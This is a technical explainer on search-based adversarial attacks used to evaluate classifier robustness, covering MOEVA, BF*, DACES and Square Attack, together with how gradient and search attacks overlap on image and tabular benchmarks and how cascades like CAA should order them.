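The Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack (MOEVA) is the genetic search that Simonetto and colleagues used on tabular data, including their random forests. MOEVA has three separate objectives and tries to make each as small as possible:

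$$J_1(z) = p_y(z), \qquad J_2(z) = \lVert z - x \rVert_2, \qquad J_3(z) = \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(z, \omega_i).$$

Here $p_y$ is the model's score for the class the attacker wants to evade, such as "will default". The second objective is the distance to the original row. The third is the sum of the constraint violations, measured with the same penalties as CPGD. A row is a valid adversarial example if $J_1$ is below the classification threshold, $J_2$ is at most ε and $J_3$ is exactly zero.

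The population starts as identical copies of the original row. In preliminary experiments, Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than random rows, because the original already satisfies every constraint. Each generation then goes through four steps:

1. MOEVA picks pairs of parents. The main text of the 2021 paper describes a tournament in which the better of two candidates becomes a parent, while the algorithm in the appendix picks parents at random.
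2. It cuts both parents at the same two places and swaps the middle parts. If all the features in a relation come from the same parent, the child still satisfies that relation.
3. It mutates the features that the attacker may change. This operator respects every constraint on a single feature, such as a minimum or a maximum, but it can break relations between features.
4. It adds the children to the population, scores everything on the three objectives, and decides which rows survive.

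The survival step comes from R-NSGA-III, a general-purpose genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It uses Pareto dominance to compare rows that do well on different objectives.

### Pareto dominance

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The four rows below are invented. The classification threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.5, so none of the candidates is a valid adversarial example yet.

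| Candidate | Score of the class to evade | Distance | Constraint violation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.35 |

A dominates D because it is lower in all three columns. No candidate dominates A, B or C, so these three form the first Pareto front. A is valid and close to the original but doesn't fool the classifier, B fools the classifier but breaks a constraint, and C lies between them. The algorithm sets all three aside and finds the non-dominated candidates among the rest, which here gives a second front containing only D. It then fills the next generation front by front. If a front is too large for the remaining places, the algorithm chooses candidates from it that lie in different directions in the space of objectives, to keep the population varied.

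A single loss would have to combine the three objectives, for example in a weighted sum. With equal weights, A comes first, and if the score counts three times as much as the other two, B does. No choice of weights puts C first, because the average of A and B is 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10, which is lower than C in every column. An attack that keeps only the candidate with the best weighted sum would therefore drop C, although C might be only a few mutations away from success.

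A weighted loss can also stall a gradient attack. If lowering one feature raises both the classification loss and the constraint penalty by 0.3, the two effects cancel in CPGD's loss, which subtracts the penalty. The attack then leaves that feature unchanged, even though the row is still correctly classified. MOEVA can keep both the original row and the changed one because neither dominates the other, and later mutations may repair the constraint violation.

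On the Lending Club network, MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of the rows and CPGD on 9.85%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of using separate objectives, because MOEVA also searches with a population of candidates instead of following a gradient. Separating the two effects would require running the same genetic algorithm with a single weighted loss.

Separate objectives have a weakness too, because a population can contain rows that satisfy each requirement without containing one that satisfies them all. On a random forest that detects malicious programs, MOEVA found, for every input, a valid row within the distance limit and a row that fooled the classifier. But it found a single row that met all these requirements for only 39.30% of the inputs.

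### BF*

BF* treats the attack as a search for a path through a graph. Each node is a version of the input row, and each edge is an allowed change with a cost, such as moving one feature to a neighbouring value. BF* starts from the original row and explores the most promising nodes first, looking for a low-cost path to a row that the classifier mislabels. Kulynych and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018.

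BF* searches a graph, which needs separate nodes, so Simonetto and colleagues divided each numerical feature into 150 bins. They limited the search to 100 iterations. BF* can handle categorical and fixed features, but not relations between features. In their tests on 20 neural networks, a BF* run took between 12 and 10,472 seconds, while a MOEVA run took between 48 and 165. BF* succeeded on fewer inputs than MOEVA for 17 of the networks.

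### Search with labels alone

Square Attack, GenAttack, and MOEVA all need the model's scores. If a small change lowers the correct class's probability from 0.90 to 0.88, the label stays the same, but the lower score shows that the change helped. But when a classifier is very confident, single precision may round the probability of every wrong class to zero. GenAttack then can't rank its candidates, for much the same reason that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Square Attack avoids this problem if the tester gives it the logits.

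A label-only attack works without scores and is harder to guide. Around most inputs, every nearby candidate has the same label. In 2026 Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, presented DACES, a label-only attack built on the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES). Instead of crossing parents, CMA-ES draws its candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones:

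$$c^{(k+1)} = c^{(k)} + \gamma \sum_i w_i \left(z_{(i)} - c^{(k)}\right),$$

where $c$ is the centre, γ is a learning rate, $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th best candidate, and better candidates have larger weights $w_i$. The algorithm also adjusts the width of the distribution in each direction, so it samples more widely where wide steps have paid off. DACES usually draws 23 candidates per generation.

DACES searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. Its fitness is the distance to the original image, plus a very large penalty if the label is still correct. Adversarial candidates therefore rank first, in order of distance. The attack starts at the original image, where usually every candidate keeps the correct label and gets the same penalty. The nearest candidates would then rank best, and selection would not move the distribution outwards. To prevent this, DACES keeps the centre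 fixed at first and widens the distribution in every generation until some candidates cross the decision boundary. Normal optimisation then begins.

The attack also saves queries by checking only some of the labels:

1. As long as the population is far beyond the boundary, DACES checks only the candidate nearest to the original image. If the classifier mislabels that one, the attack assumes that the others are adversarial too.
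2. Once the nearest candidate gets the correct label, DACES checks the six candidates that influence the next distribution most.
3. When about three quarters of those six have the correct label, it checks all 23.

With 30,000 queries and 23 checks per generation, the attack could run for about 1,300 generations. Duwe and colleagues report that the selective checks allow 80% more, which would be roughly 2,300.

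DACES was compared with four other label-only attacks, using 200 images per network. On seven networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its average perturbation over the whole run was 21% lower than that of the next best attack, HopSkipJumpAttack. But against a vision transformer, an attack called CGBA scored about twice as well as DACES. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, DACES had the third-best average of the five attacks.

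On a graphics processor, DACES took 25.0 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 75.2 for CGBA and 300.5 for an older CMA-ES attack that creates only one new candidate at a time. A graphics processor can classify many images at once, which suits an attack with a large population. On an ordinary processor, DACES took 4,332 seconds per image.

Duwe and colleagues also report that DACES succeeds on 100% of images. DACES has no fixed distance limit, and any classifier will fail if an image changes enough, so this result doesn't mean that robust accuracy is 0%. To get the robust accuracy at a given ε, the tester has to count as successes only the attacks whose final distance is at most ε.

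### Search inside an image generator

An evolutionary attack can also work without an original image. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, search the inputs of a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. They choose the class of picture to generate, then evolve the list until the classifier mislabels the picture. For CIFAR-10 the list has only 80 numbers, whereas an image has 3,072 colour values.

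They tried two fitness functions. The simpler one rewards low confidence in the top class. The more successful one rewards a small gap between the two most probable classes and a low probability for the requested class:

$$F(v) = 1 - \left(p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}\right) + 1 - p_y ,$$

where $v$ is the list of numbers and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities. With it, the classifier mislabelled 35% of the generated images of handwritten digits and 75% of the generated CIFAR-10 images. The evolutionary search found 36% more errors on CIFAR-10 than a local search with random restarts and the same number of evaluations.

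These percentages are not comparable with the success rates of the other attacks, because they are shares of all the images that the search generated, not of a given set of test images. The method also has no ε to guarantee that the true class stays the same. If the generator is asked for a "3" but draws something that looks like a "9", a classifier that answers "9" may be right. The attack can find kinds of mistakes that a small ε-ball excludes, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy.

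### Model evaluations per input

The settings that Simonetto and colleagues used in CAA give a direct comparison between search and gradients. MOEVA runs for 100 generations and creates 100 offspring in each. CAPGD runs for 10 iterations from two starting points. For each input this gives

$$100 \times 100 = 10{,}000 \ \text{model evaluations}, \qquad 2 \times 10 = 20 \ \text{gradient steps}.$$

An evaluation is one forward pass, while a gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 20 gradient steps take about as much as 60 evaluations. On this estimate, MOEVA does more than 160 times as much model computation as 20 gradient steps.

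The measured difference in time is smaller. On the 20 networks, a CAPGD run took 1 to 9 seconds, and MOEVA took about 11 to 75 times as long on the same network. One likely reason is that a computer can evaluate all 100 offspring of a generation together, while gradient steps must run one after another. Fixed overhead, such as checking constraints, also takes up a larger share of a short run.

The number of evaluations varies widely between search attacks:

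| Attack and setting | Output needed | Evaluations per input |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack in AutoAttack | scores | up to 5,000 |
| GenAttack on CIFAR-10 | scores | median 804 if successful, limit 100,000 |
| GenAttack on ImageNet | scores | median 11,081 if successful, limit 1,000,000 |
| MOEVA in CAA | scores | 10,000 |
| DACES | labels | 30,000 |

GenAttack's median query counts leave out failed attacks, so they understate how many queries a robustness test would need. On CIFAR-10 it failed on 3.5% of the images. If each failure used the full 100,000 queries, the failures alone added an average of 3,500 queries per attacked image, more than four times the median. On a robust classifier most attacks fail, and each failure uses the whole query budget. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images withstand Square Attack, it uses 25 million evaluations on those images alone. MOEVA, as Simonetto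 and colleagues describe it, always runs all its generations, so an easy input takes as many evaluations as a hard one.

### When does search fail?

The main difficulty is the number of dimensions. For a small step of fixed length, the change in loss is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. For a random step in $d$ dimensions, the size of that cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A random step on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, therefore changes the loss by roughly 1/55 as much as a gradient step of the same length. On a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the ratio is about 1/518. In both cases, about half of random steps move the loss in the wrong direction.

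Search attacks on large images usually look for a coarse pattern and enlarge it, which leaves fewer values to search. DACES, for example, can search a grid of 16 by 16 pixels and turn each pixel into a block of 14 by 14. It also tracks the width of its distribution for each value separately and ignores how the values vary together. A complete table of how they vary together would have about 22.7 billion entries for a full ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Alzantot and colleagues combined coarse patterns with a mutation rate that falls when progress stops, which reduced GenAttack's median number of queries on ImageNet from 97,493 to 11,081. However, a coarse search can't produce fine detail, so it misses any adversarial example that depends on it.

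A small query budget can stop a search before it has found a useful direction. With 100 generations, MOEVA was still slowly lowering the classifier's score on most of the CTU-13 network traffic data. Simonetto and colleagues then raised the limit to 1,000. The best algorithm can also change with the budget. DACES was the strongest label-only attack against two ImageNet networks above 3,000 queries, but Triangle Attack, a simpler geometric method, found smaller changes to the images below that number.

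Genetic algorithms also have settings that the tester must choose. A larger population explores more in each generation, but every member requires a query. Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six after testing on 20 images. Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared 81 combinations of population size, number of generations, crossover rate and mutation rate, running each 30 times. The best combination for digits differed from the best for CIFAR-10. Duwe and colleagues used an automatic configuration program to choose the settings for DACES.

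In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues presented MOEVA as an attack that needs no parameter tuning, but in 2024 they listed its many settings and the computation it requires among its drawbacks. Poor settings make the classifier look more robust than it is, as a poor step size does in PGD.

A search needs more queries when the classifier is randomized, because a candidate may score well by luck. Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack against a defence that deletes about half of an image's pixels at random and reconstructs them. They ran the model 32 times on each candidate and averaged the fitness. The attack succeeded on 70% of the CIFAR-10 images, at an ℓ∞ limit three times as large as in the undefended test, and the median successful attack took about 188,000 queries (5,888 × 32).

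## Do gradient and search attacks succeed on different inputs?

On most of the image classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack broke almost no images that the gradient attacks had missed. The exceptions were classifiers of handwritten digits and one network with a discontinuous output. On tabular data, gradient and search attacks differ more often, and on many models each breaks rows that the other misses.

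### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines three gradient attacks with one search attack and keeps the same settings for every model:

| Attack | Family | Runs per image | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | gradient | 1 | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | gradient | 9, one per target class | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | gradient | 9, one per target class | 900 steps |
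| Square Attack | search | 1 | 5,000 queries |

If a gradient step takes about as much compute as three queries, the 1,900 gradient steps are equivalent to about 5,700 queries. The two families of attacks therefore have similar compute budgets, so the budget alone is unlikely to explain a difference between their results.

Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Targeting also made the attacks stronger on colour photographs. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR with five restarts.

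They give two reasons for combining different kinds of attack. First, any one attack may fail badly on some classifier, though in their tests at least one of the four always worked well. Second, two attacks with similar success rates on the same classifier may succeed on different images. Reporting the best single result would address the first problem, but the second requires checking whether any of the attacks succeeds on each image.

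The main test of AutoAttack covered 49 deterministic classifiers (those without random components) from recent papers on defences. Of these, 43 were built to resist ℓ∞ attacks and 6 to resist ℓ2 attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining classifier, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure.

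Better gradient attacks account for most of these corrections. APGD with targeted DLR alone gave a lower figure than the original paper reported on 45 models, and targeted FAB did so on 39. Square Attack did so on 17, including all nine models for MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### How much did search add on images?

The published results give each attack's robust accuracy without listing the images it broke. Part of the overlap follows from the totals anyway. Let $R_A$ be the robust accuracy under attack A alone and $R_{\text{ens}}$ the robust accuracy under the whole ensemble. An image counts towards the first figure but not the second only if A misses it and another attack breaks it. Therefore

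$$R_A - R_{\text{ens}} = \text{share of images that A misses and at least one other attack breaks.}$$

If A is Square Attack, the difference is exactly the share of images that only gradient attacks broke. If A is the best gradient attack, the difference is an upper limit on the share that only Square Attack broke, because the other two gradient attacks may have broken some of the images that A missed.

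Three models show how much the result can vary (robust accuracy in per cent):

| | Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Madry and colleagues, MNIST | Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.69 | 98.53 | 79.28 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 61.74 | 90.57 | 39.99 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 59.54 | 90.57 | 32.34 |
| Targeted FAB | 60.12 | 93.69 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 66.63 | 88.56 | 20.44 |
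| AutoAttack | 59.53 | 88.50 | 18.50 |

On the model by Carmon and colleagues, robust accuracy is 0.01 percentage points lower under the whole ensemble than under targeted APGD alone. The test set has 10,000 images, so the other three attacks together added one image. Targeted APGD therefore broke at least 2,305 of the 2,306 images that Square Attack broke, and leaving out Square Attack would have changed the result by at most one image. The gradient attacks also broke 710 images that Square Attack missed.

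On the MNIST model, by contrast, Square Attack broke 997 images, and the three gradient attacks broke only 6 that it missed. Without Square Attack, the measured robust accuracy could have been up to 2.07 percentage points higher.

On the discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues, the gradient attacks and the search-based Square Attack each succeeded on some images where the other failed. The gradient attacks succeeded on 194 images that Square Attack missed. Square Attack succeeded on up to 1,384 images that every gradient attack missed, and the exact number depends on how many of the same images the two APGD attacks succeeded on.

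The model by Carmon and colleagues is typical. Croce and Hein list 46 of the 49 models in their main results, and a gradient attack was the best single attack on 36 of those 46. On 24 of the 36, robust accuracy under the whole ensemble was at most 0.1 points lower than under the best gradient attack. On all six models built to resist ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy was the same under the ensemble as under targeted APGD.

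Among the 36 models, the largest gap between the ensemble and the best single attack was 2.17 points, on a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang. Robust accuracy was 29.73% under targeted APGD, 29.10% under targeted FAB, 66.77% under Square Attack, and 26.93% under the ensemble. Square Attack was much weaker than the other two, so most of the gain probably came from APGD and FAB, both gradient-based attacks, breaking different images.

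The other ten models are the network by Xiao and colleagues and the nine MNIST models. On one MNIST model, both Square Attack and targeted APGD reduced robust accuracy to 0%. On the other eight, robust accuracy was 0.61 to 5.56 points lower under Square Attack than under AutoAttack's best gradient attack. Adding the gradient attacks to Square Attack never lowered robust accuracy by more than a further 0.14 points.

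Part of this lead comes from the choice of gradient attacks, since the untargeted versions of APGD and FAB usually did better than the targeted ones on MNIST, unlike on colour photographs. But Square Attack also beat the untargeted versions on all eight models. The larger perturbation limit on MNIST may also contribute. It is 0.3 of the full brightness range, compared with about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and a gradient is a less reliable guide over a larger distance.

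One of the MNIST models, by Zhang and colleagues, has a mathematically proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Targeted APGD reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a 1.56-point range. Square Attack reduced it to 93.97%, and the ensemble of all four attacks to 93.96%, which narrows the range to 0.64 points. At most 0.64% of the images can therefore have adversarial examples that all four attacks missed.

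### How badly can each attack fail?

Averages hide the occasional large failure. For each attack, the table gives the model on which it fell furthest behind the best single attack:

| Attack | Model | Its robust accuracy | Best single attack | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.48 |
| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70.90 |
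| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.84 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.90 |

APGD with targeted DLR is the most reliable of the four attacks. It fell furthest short on the network by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack was the best single attack. Square Attack makes up for the gradient attacks' largest joint failure, but it is a poor replacement for them because it can be far too weak.

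A search attack can also show that a gradient attack uses a badly chosen loss. Square Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy on 7 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ limit. On the Atzmon model, whose cross-entropy gradient vanishes, robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 47.99% under Square Attack. A tester would have known from these two results alone that something was wrong with the gradient. APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered robust accuracy further than Square Attack on six of the seven models, so the best remedy in those cases was a better gradient attack.

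Square Attack contributed less against classifiers with random components. On a CIFAR-10 defence that averages five networks with added noise, Square Attack left 78.61% accuracy, while APGD with cross-entropy left 48.81%. Croce and Hein averaged each Square Attack candidate over 20 runs of the classifier and limited the attack to 1,000 iterations to save time. On another randomized model, by Yang and colleagues, they ran only APGD with its two losses. Cross-entropy alone left 30.1% accuracy, and the two losses together left 26.3%. For each image, they counted whichever of the two attacks did better on average over five runs, so chance may explain part of the improvement from adding the second loss.

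### Tabular data

CAA runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on 20 neural networks, one for each combination of five architectures and four datasets (URL, Lending Club, CTU-13 and WiDS, which contains medical records of intensive-care patients). They attacked only correctly classified rows from the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic, so the accuracies below refer to that class alone.

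Gradient and search attacks succeed on partly different inputs. Summed over all 20 networks, the gradient attack CAPGD broke 477 rows that neither search attack, MOEVA or BF*, broke. MOEVA broke 953 rows that neither CAPGD nor BF* broke. BF* added only 5 rows to the combined successes of CAPGD and MOEVA, so CAA uses only those two.

A row counted as broken if an attack succeeded in any of five runs with different random seeds, so an attack was less likely to miss a row through bad luck alone. CAPGD broke 6,732 rows, according to the same paper's comparison of gradient attacks, and about 93% of those were also broken by at least one search attack. The search attacks all missed the other 7%, roughly 470 rows, which is enough to matter.

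The results differ widely between networks, which the totals don't show. The last two columns below are each component's robust accuracy minus CAA's. They are approximate because the published figures are averages over five runs and MOEVA's results vary from run to run. All numbers are percentages of the attacked class.

| Dataset and architecture | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Broken only by CAPGD | Broken only by MOEVA |
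|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Lending Club, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 21.7 | 0.2 |
| URL, VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| CTU-13, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On CTU-13 with TabNet, a gradient attack alone would have made a completely vulnerable network look almost perfectly robust. On Lending Club with VIME, the gradient attack accounted for nearly all the successful attacks, and MOEVA alone would have overstated the robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

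The URL network with VIME is a clear example of Croce and Hein's second reason for diversity. Robust accuracy is almost the same under CAPGD (56.3%) and MOEVA (56.5%), but the two attacks succeed on partly different inputs. CAA breaks 43.0% of the rows in the attacked class, and for about a third of those rows, only one of the two attacks succeeded. On WiDS with TabNet, combining the attacks results in roughly half the robust accuracy of CAPGD alone.

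In Simonetto and colleagues' results, CAPGD left a lower robust accuracy than MOEVA on 10 networks, MOEVA did better on 8, and neither succeeded on the remaining 2. This is more even than their description of gradient attacks on tabular data as faster but less successful than search. CAA, which combines the two attacks, left a lower robust accuracy than either alone on all 15 networks outside CTU-13, though on some of them the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. MOEVA's lead in the total counts comes partly from CTU-13, where CAPGD never succeeded, so none of MOEVA's successes could overlap with CAPGD's.

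The domain constraints probably explain much of this pattern. CTU-13 has 360 relations between features, while WiDS has 30, all of them linear, and CAPGD beat MOEVA on all five WiDS networks. The number of features does not explain the difference, since CTU-13 has more features than WiDS (756 compared with 186), which should make search harder. The NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper keeps the June preprint's robust accuracies and overlap counts, and adds that CAPGD becomes less effective when there are more constraints or more features in each constraint.

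Valid adversarial examples are not always rare on CTU-13. BF* cannot handle relations between features, yet it reduced TabNet's accuracy there from 96.1% to 13.0%, so it must have found many changes that happened to preserve the relations. CAPGD found none of these, so its failure is better evidence of a problem with the penalties' gradients than of the network's robustness.

BF* also produced the only result that beat CAA, leaving 53.0% on Lending Club with STG, while CAA left 53.6%. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the difference to the few rows that only BF* could break. Adding BF* to CAA would have brought a small gain but required a long running time.

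MOEVA does far more computation per row than CAPGD, so the computing budgets are much less equal here than in AutoAttack. A longer gradient attack might therefore break some of the rows that only MOEVA broke. The difference in budget cannot explain why CAPGD breaks some rows that MOEVA misses.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network whose developers train it in advance on millions of artificial tables. To use it, a person supplies labelled rows from her own dataset, called the context, together with the rows to classify. The model predicts the missing labels without any further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with CAPGD alone and with CAA. They used the original settings of both attacks and the same distance limit of 0.5, and gave the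 attacker access to the model's weights and its context. CTU-13 has too many features for these models, so they used the other three datasets:

| Model and dataset | No attack | CAPGD | CAA | Further drop with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, Lending Club | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 13.4 points |
| TabPFNv2, URL | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 22.4 points |
| TabPFNv2, WiDS | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% | 18.4 points |
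| TabICL, Lending Club | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 8.3 points |
| TabICL, URL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% | 62.7 points |
| TabICL, WiDS | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 7.7 points |

Search lowered the figure substantially in all six cases. On WiDS, by contrast, it lowered the figures of the five ordinary neural networks by at most 2.4 points. The results do not include MOEVA alone, so we cannot tell from them how much the gradient attack adds to search.

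Omitting the search attack can change how models rank, as well as their measured robustness. Among the seven neural networks that Djilani and colleagues tested on the URL dataset, TabICL was the most robust under CAPGD, with STG second at 71.5%. Under CAA, TabICL fell to fourth and STG led with 56.9%. A company that chose a phishing detector by the CAPGD results would have picked TabICL, even though CAA succeeds against it on most inputs.

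The gap grew when Djilani and colleagues tried to make the models more robust. Their method replaces rows in the context with adversarial versions, without changing the model's weights. With rows from CAPGD, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on URL rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA. The defence blocked CAPGD without removing most of the adversarial examples. With rows from CAA instead, robust accuracy under CAA rose to 69.4%.

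Ordinary adversarial training can have a similar effect. On URL, the RLN network without it had a robust accuracy of 11.5% under CAPGD and 10.6% under CAA, so adding search made little difference. After adversarial training with PGD, the same architecture had 81.3% under CAPGD and 52.3% under CAA. The defence greatly improved robustness, but CAPGD alone would have overstated the trained model's robust accuracy by 29 points. On Lending Club, the gap for the adversarially trained RLN was only 1.3 points. How much search helps against one version of a model is therefore a weak predictor of how much it will help against another.

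Djilani and colleagues also tested random forests and XGBoost, another classifier made of decision trees. Only the search part of CAA can run on these models, so there is no overlap with the gradient part to measure.

### Is search superfluous on honestly trained image models?

A sceptic could accept the tabular results and still object to running Square Attack on image models that use ordinary adversarial training and nothing that might mask the gradients. For most such CIFAR-10 models, a good gradient attack and the whole ensemble give robust accuracies within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. Square Attack therefore uses thousands of queries on each surviving image to confirm a result the tester already has.

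The objection is largely correct for this group of models. If someone knew in advance that a classifier belonged to it, leaving out Square Attack would rarely change the result meaningfully. But standard adversarial training does not guarantee that gradient attacks are sufficient. Madry and colleagues used it for both their CIFAR-10 and MNIST models. On the CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 44.28% under targeted APGD and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so Square Attack lowered it by at most 0.24 points. On the MNIST model, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks.

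An evaluator also seldom knows which kind of model they are testing. Before the independent test, the published robust accuracies of 62.5% for the model by Carmon and colleagues and 52.4% for the one by Xiao and colleagues both looked plausible. The best gradient attack reduced them to 59.54% and 32.34%, but an evaluator could not tell from these two numbers that the first was nearly final and the second was still almost 14 points too high. FAB's complete failure on the second model was a hint, but an evaluator who had run only APGD would not have seen it.

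Square Attack can help check for gradient masking even when it breaks no additional images. On the model by Carmon and colleagues, it did 7 points worse than targeted APGD, as one would expect if the gradients work. Had it done better, that would have been a strong sign of masking. Its worse result is weaker evidence that the gradients work, since a defence can hamper both kinds of attack.

An unnecessary search wastes computing time, though less if it runs only on images for which the gradient attacks failed. Omitting a needed search can leave the robust accuracy several points too high on MNIST and perhaps 14 points too high on a network like that of Xiao and colleagues. A developer who compares many versions of the same image model could reasonably use gradient attacks for the intermediate versions and add search for the version she reports. She should run the search again if she changes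 the training method or the architecture.

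## In what order should the attacks run, and how much time does that save?

When a suite contains a fast attack and a slow one, the tester can run the fast one first and the slow one only on the inputs where the fast one fails. This gives the same robust accuracy as running both on everything, and it saves time on every input where the fast attack succeeds. CAA, which works this way, took 45% less time in total than MOEVA alone on the 15 networks for URL, Lending Club and WiDS, but 13% more on the five CTU-13 networks, where the gradient attack never succeeded.

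### Three ways to combine attacks

The simplest approach is to run every attack on every input. This takes the most time, but it gives a full record of which attacks break which inputs.

A cascade removes an input as soon as one attack breaks it. Suppose again that there are 100 inputs, and that attack A breaks 60 and attack B breaks 70. Running both attacks on every input takes 200 runs. A cascade that starts with A takes 140, with 100 runs of A and 40 of B. The robust accuracy stays the same, because an input counts as broken once any attack breaks it. The order of the attacks doesn't affect robust accuracy either, apart from random variation between runs.

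However, B never runs on the 60 inputs that A broke, so the tester doesn't learn B's own success rate. This can hide a warning sign, since a search attack that does better than a gradient attack suggests gradient masking. Also running B on a small random sample of those 60 inputs would let the tester estimate its success rate and compare it with A's, with little extra computation.

In a chain, each attack starts from the output of the one before. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm to find good chains. Because the combined changes can exceed the perturbation limit, it projects the input back within the limit between attacks. A chain of two attacks may break inputs that neither can break from the original, but it may also miss inputs that the second would have broken on its own. The second attack can also undo a success of the first, so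 a tester who checks only the final output can miss that success.

| Arrangement | Inputs broken | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks on all inputs | all that at least one attack breaks | every attack on every input |
| Cascade | the same | later attacks only on survivors |
| Chain | possibly more, possibly fewer | every attack on every input, unless it stops at a success |

### How CAA passes rows from CAPGD to MOEVA

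CAA is a cascade with two attacks. Simonetto and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. CAA runs the classifier on the unmodified rows. Those that it already mislabels need no attack, so they go straight to the output.
2. It runs CAPGD on the remaining rows.
3. It checks each result. An altered row counts as a success only if it satisfies every domain constraint, gets a wrong label, and lies within ε of the original.
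4. It adds the successful rows to the output and removes their originals from the list of candidates.
5. It runs MOEVA on the originals that are left, and checks the results in the same way.
6. It adds the rows that neither attack broke to the output, unmodified.

The output then contains one version of every row, and the classifier's accuracy on these rows is its robust accuracy. A tester can also test another model on the same rows, but the rows from step 6 measure only that model's ordinary accuracy.

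The check between the two attacks prevents false successes. Without it, CAA would count a row as broken even if CAPGD's repair had pushed it past the distance limit, and MOEVA would never try that row. CAPGD can also discard a valid adversarial example from an earlier iteration, because the published algorithm returns the point with the highest combined loss, which may be invalid. The row then fails the check, and MOEVA attacks it.

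MOEVA starts from the original row and doesn't use CAPGD's failed attempt, so problems in the gradient attack can't affect the search.

### What a cascade costs

Let $c_g$ and $c_s$ be the costs per input of the gradient and the search attack, and let $s_g$ be the share of inputs that the gradient attack breaks. Every input goes through the gradient attack, and a share $1 - s_g$ goes on to the search. The average cost per input is therefore

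$$C = c_g + (1 - s_g)\,c_s .$$

Running both attacks on everything costs $c_g + c_s$, so the cascade saves $s_g c_s$. Compared with the search alone, which costs $c_s$, the cascade is cheaper if

$$c_g < s_g\,c_s .$$

Based on the running times of the 20 neural networks, running CAPGD before MOEVA saves time if CAPGD breaks more than about 1% to 9% of the rows, depending on the network. If it saves no time, the cascade may still be worth running, because it can break rows that MOEVA alone would miss.

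The same reasoning settles which attack should go first. If the search breaks a share $s_s$ of the inputs, a cascade that starts with it costs $c_s + (1 - s_s)\,c_g$. Comparing the two costs shows that the gradient attack should go first when

$$\frac{s_g}{c_g} > \frac{s_s}{c_s},$$

that is, when it breaks more inputs per second. On URL with TabTransformer, CAPGD broke 88% of the correctly classified rows in 1 second, and MOEVA broke 81% in 75 seconds. The formula predicts about 10 seconds with CAPGD first and 75 seconds with MOEVA first.

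For more than two attacks, let $r_k$ be the share of inputs that survive the first $k$ attacks. The cost becomes

$$C = c_1 + r_1 c_2 + r_2 c_3 + \dots$$

On WiDS with TabNet, CAA takes 25 seconds and fails to break about 7% of the correctly classified rows. Running the graph search BF* on only those rows, as a third stage of CAA, would add roughly 700 seconds.

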